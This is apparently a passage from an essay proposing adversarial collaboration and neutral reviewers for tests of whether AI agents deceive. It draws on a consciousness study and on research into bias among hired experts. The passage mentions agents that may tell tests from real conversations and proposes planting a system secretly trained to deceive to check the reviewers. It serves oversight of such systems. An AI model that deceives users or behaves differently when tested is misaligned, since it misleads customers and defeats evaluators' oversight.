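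Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment, their conflicting predictions and what each result would mean. Researchers committed to neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. The team did not find the lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex that the first theory predicted, and generally did not find the burst of activity that the second predicted when an image disappeared. The project took more than five years from its first planning meeting to publication and did not end the dispute.

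It still produced evidence that neither side would probably have gathered alone, and it made each side name results that would count against its theory. A developer and a critic could do the same for a deception test in weeks, since they can run an AI system thousands of times without recruiting volunteers. They would also have to agree in advance how to check that each intervention worked. Otherwise, the losing side could say that the agent hadn't understood the sentence that guaranteed the outcome.

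Routine tests probably need only one expert for each side, a joint statement of where the experts disagree, and a neutral reviewer who can order experiments. Adversarial collaboration would be worth the extra effort when the same modelling dispute keeps coming up.

### Hired experts, money and secrecy

Experts tend to favour whoever hires them, even without meaning to. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence. An adversarial review should make this bias easier to see, though it won't remove it. A reviewer could also commission some of the modelling from people who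 don't know which side asked for it.

Experts can reuse objections too. One economist testified for both Sears and Walmart, and Hersch and Bullock found that she listed quite similar missing variables in the two cases. The same variables may well matter at two large retailers, but an opponent who brings a standard list should have to show that each variable matters to the system being tested.

Money is harder to equalise, because a developer can afford to build dozens of rival models while a consumer group may struggle to check one. Hersch and Bullock propose that courts appoint economists to review statistical evidence before a judge or jury sees it, and charge each side a percentage of what the parties spend on such experts. For AI, a reviewer could also limit each side to a few rival models and give both the same number of free test runs.

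Developers will object that disclosure reveals trade secrets or helps people misuse the system. But an opponent can run many interventions by submitting prompts and reading the answers, without seeing the system's internal parameters or training data. Where the dispute depends on secret information, such as how the developer rewarded the system in training, an independent expert could inspect that information under a confidentiality agreement, as experts do in commercial lawsuits. The variables, the reference set and the guaranteed outcomes should stay public. A developer should not be able to base its own model on evidence it withholds from everyone.

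The procedure works worst when both sides make the same mistake. If a developer and its critic both assume that an agent can't tell a test from a real conversation, neither will propose a model in which it can. Two competing companies may also prefer to leave out a variable that would make them look equally bad. The consciousness experiment had a similar limit, since results that challenge two theories don't show whether a third theory is right.

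People from other fields may notice what the two sides have missed, as the traffic engineer and the psychologist would after a road accident. The reviewer could publish the joint statement and invite objections from consumer lawyers, researchers who use different methods, and customers who believe an agent misled them. The reviewer could also test the procedure by including a system that someone has secretly trained to deceive for a known reason. If neither side identifies that reason with its model, the reviewer should have less confidence in both sides' verdicts on other systems, especially where they agree.
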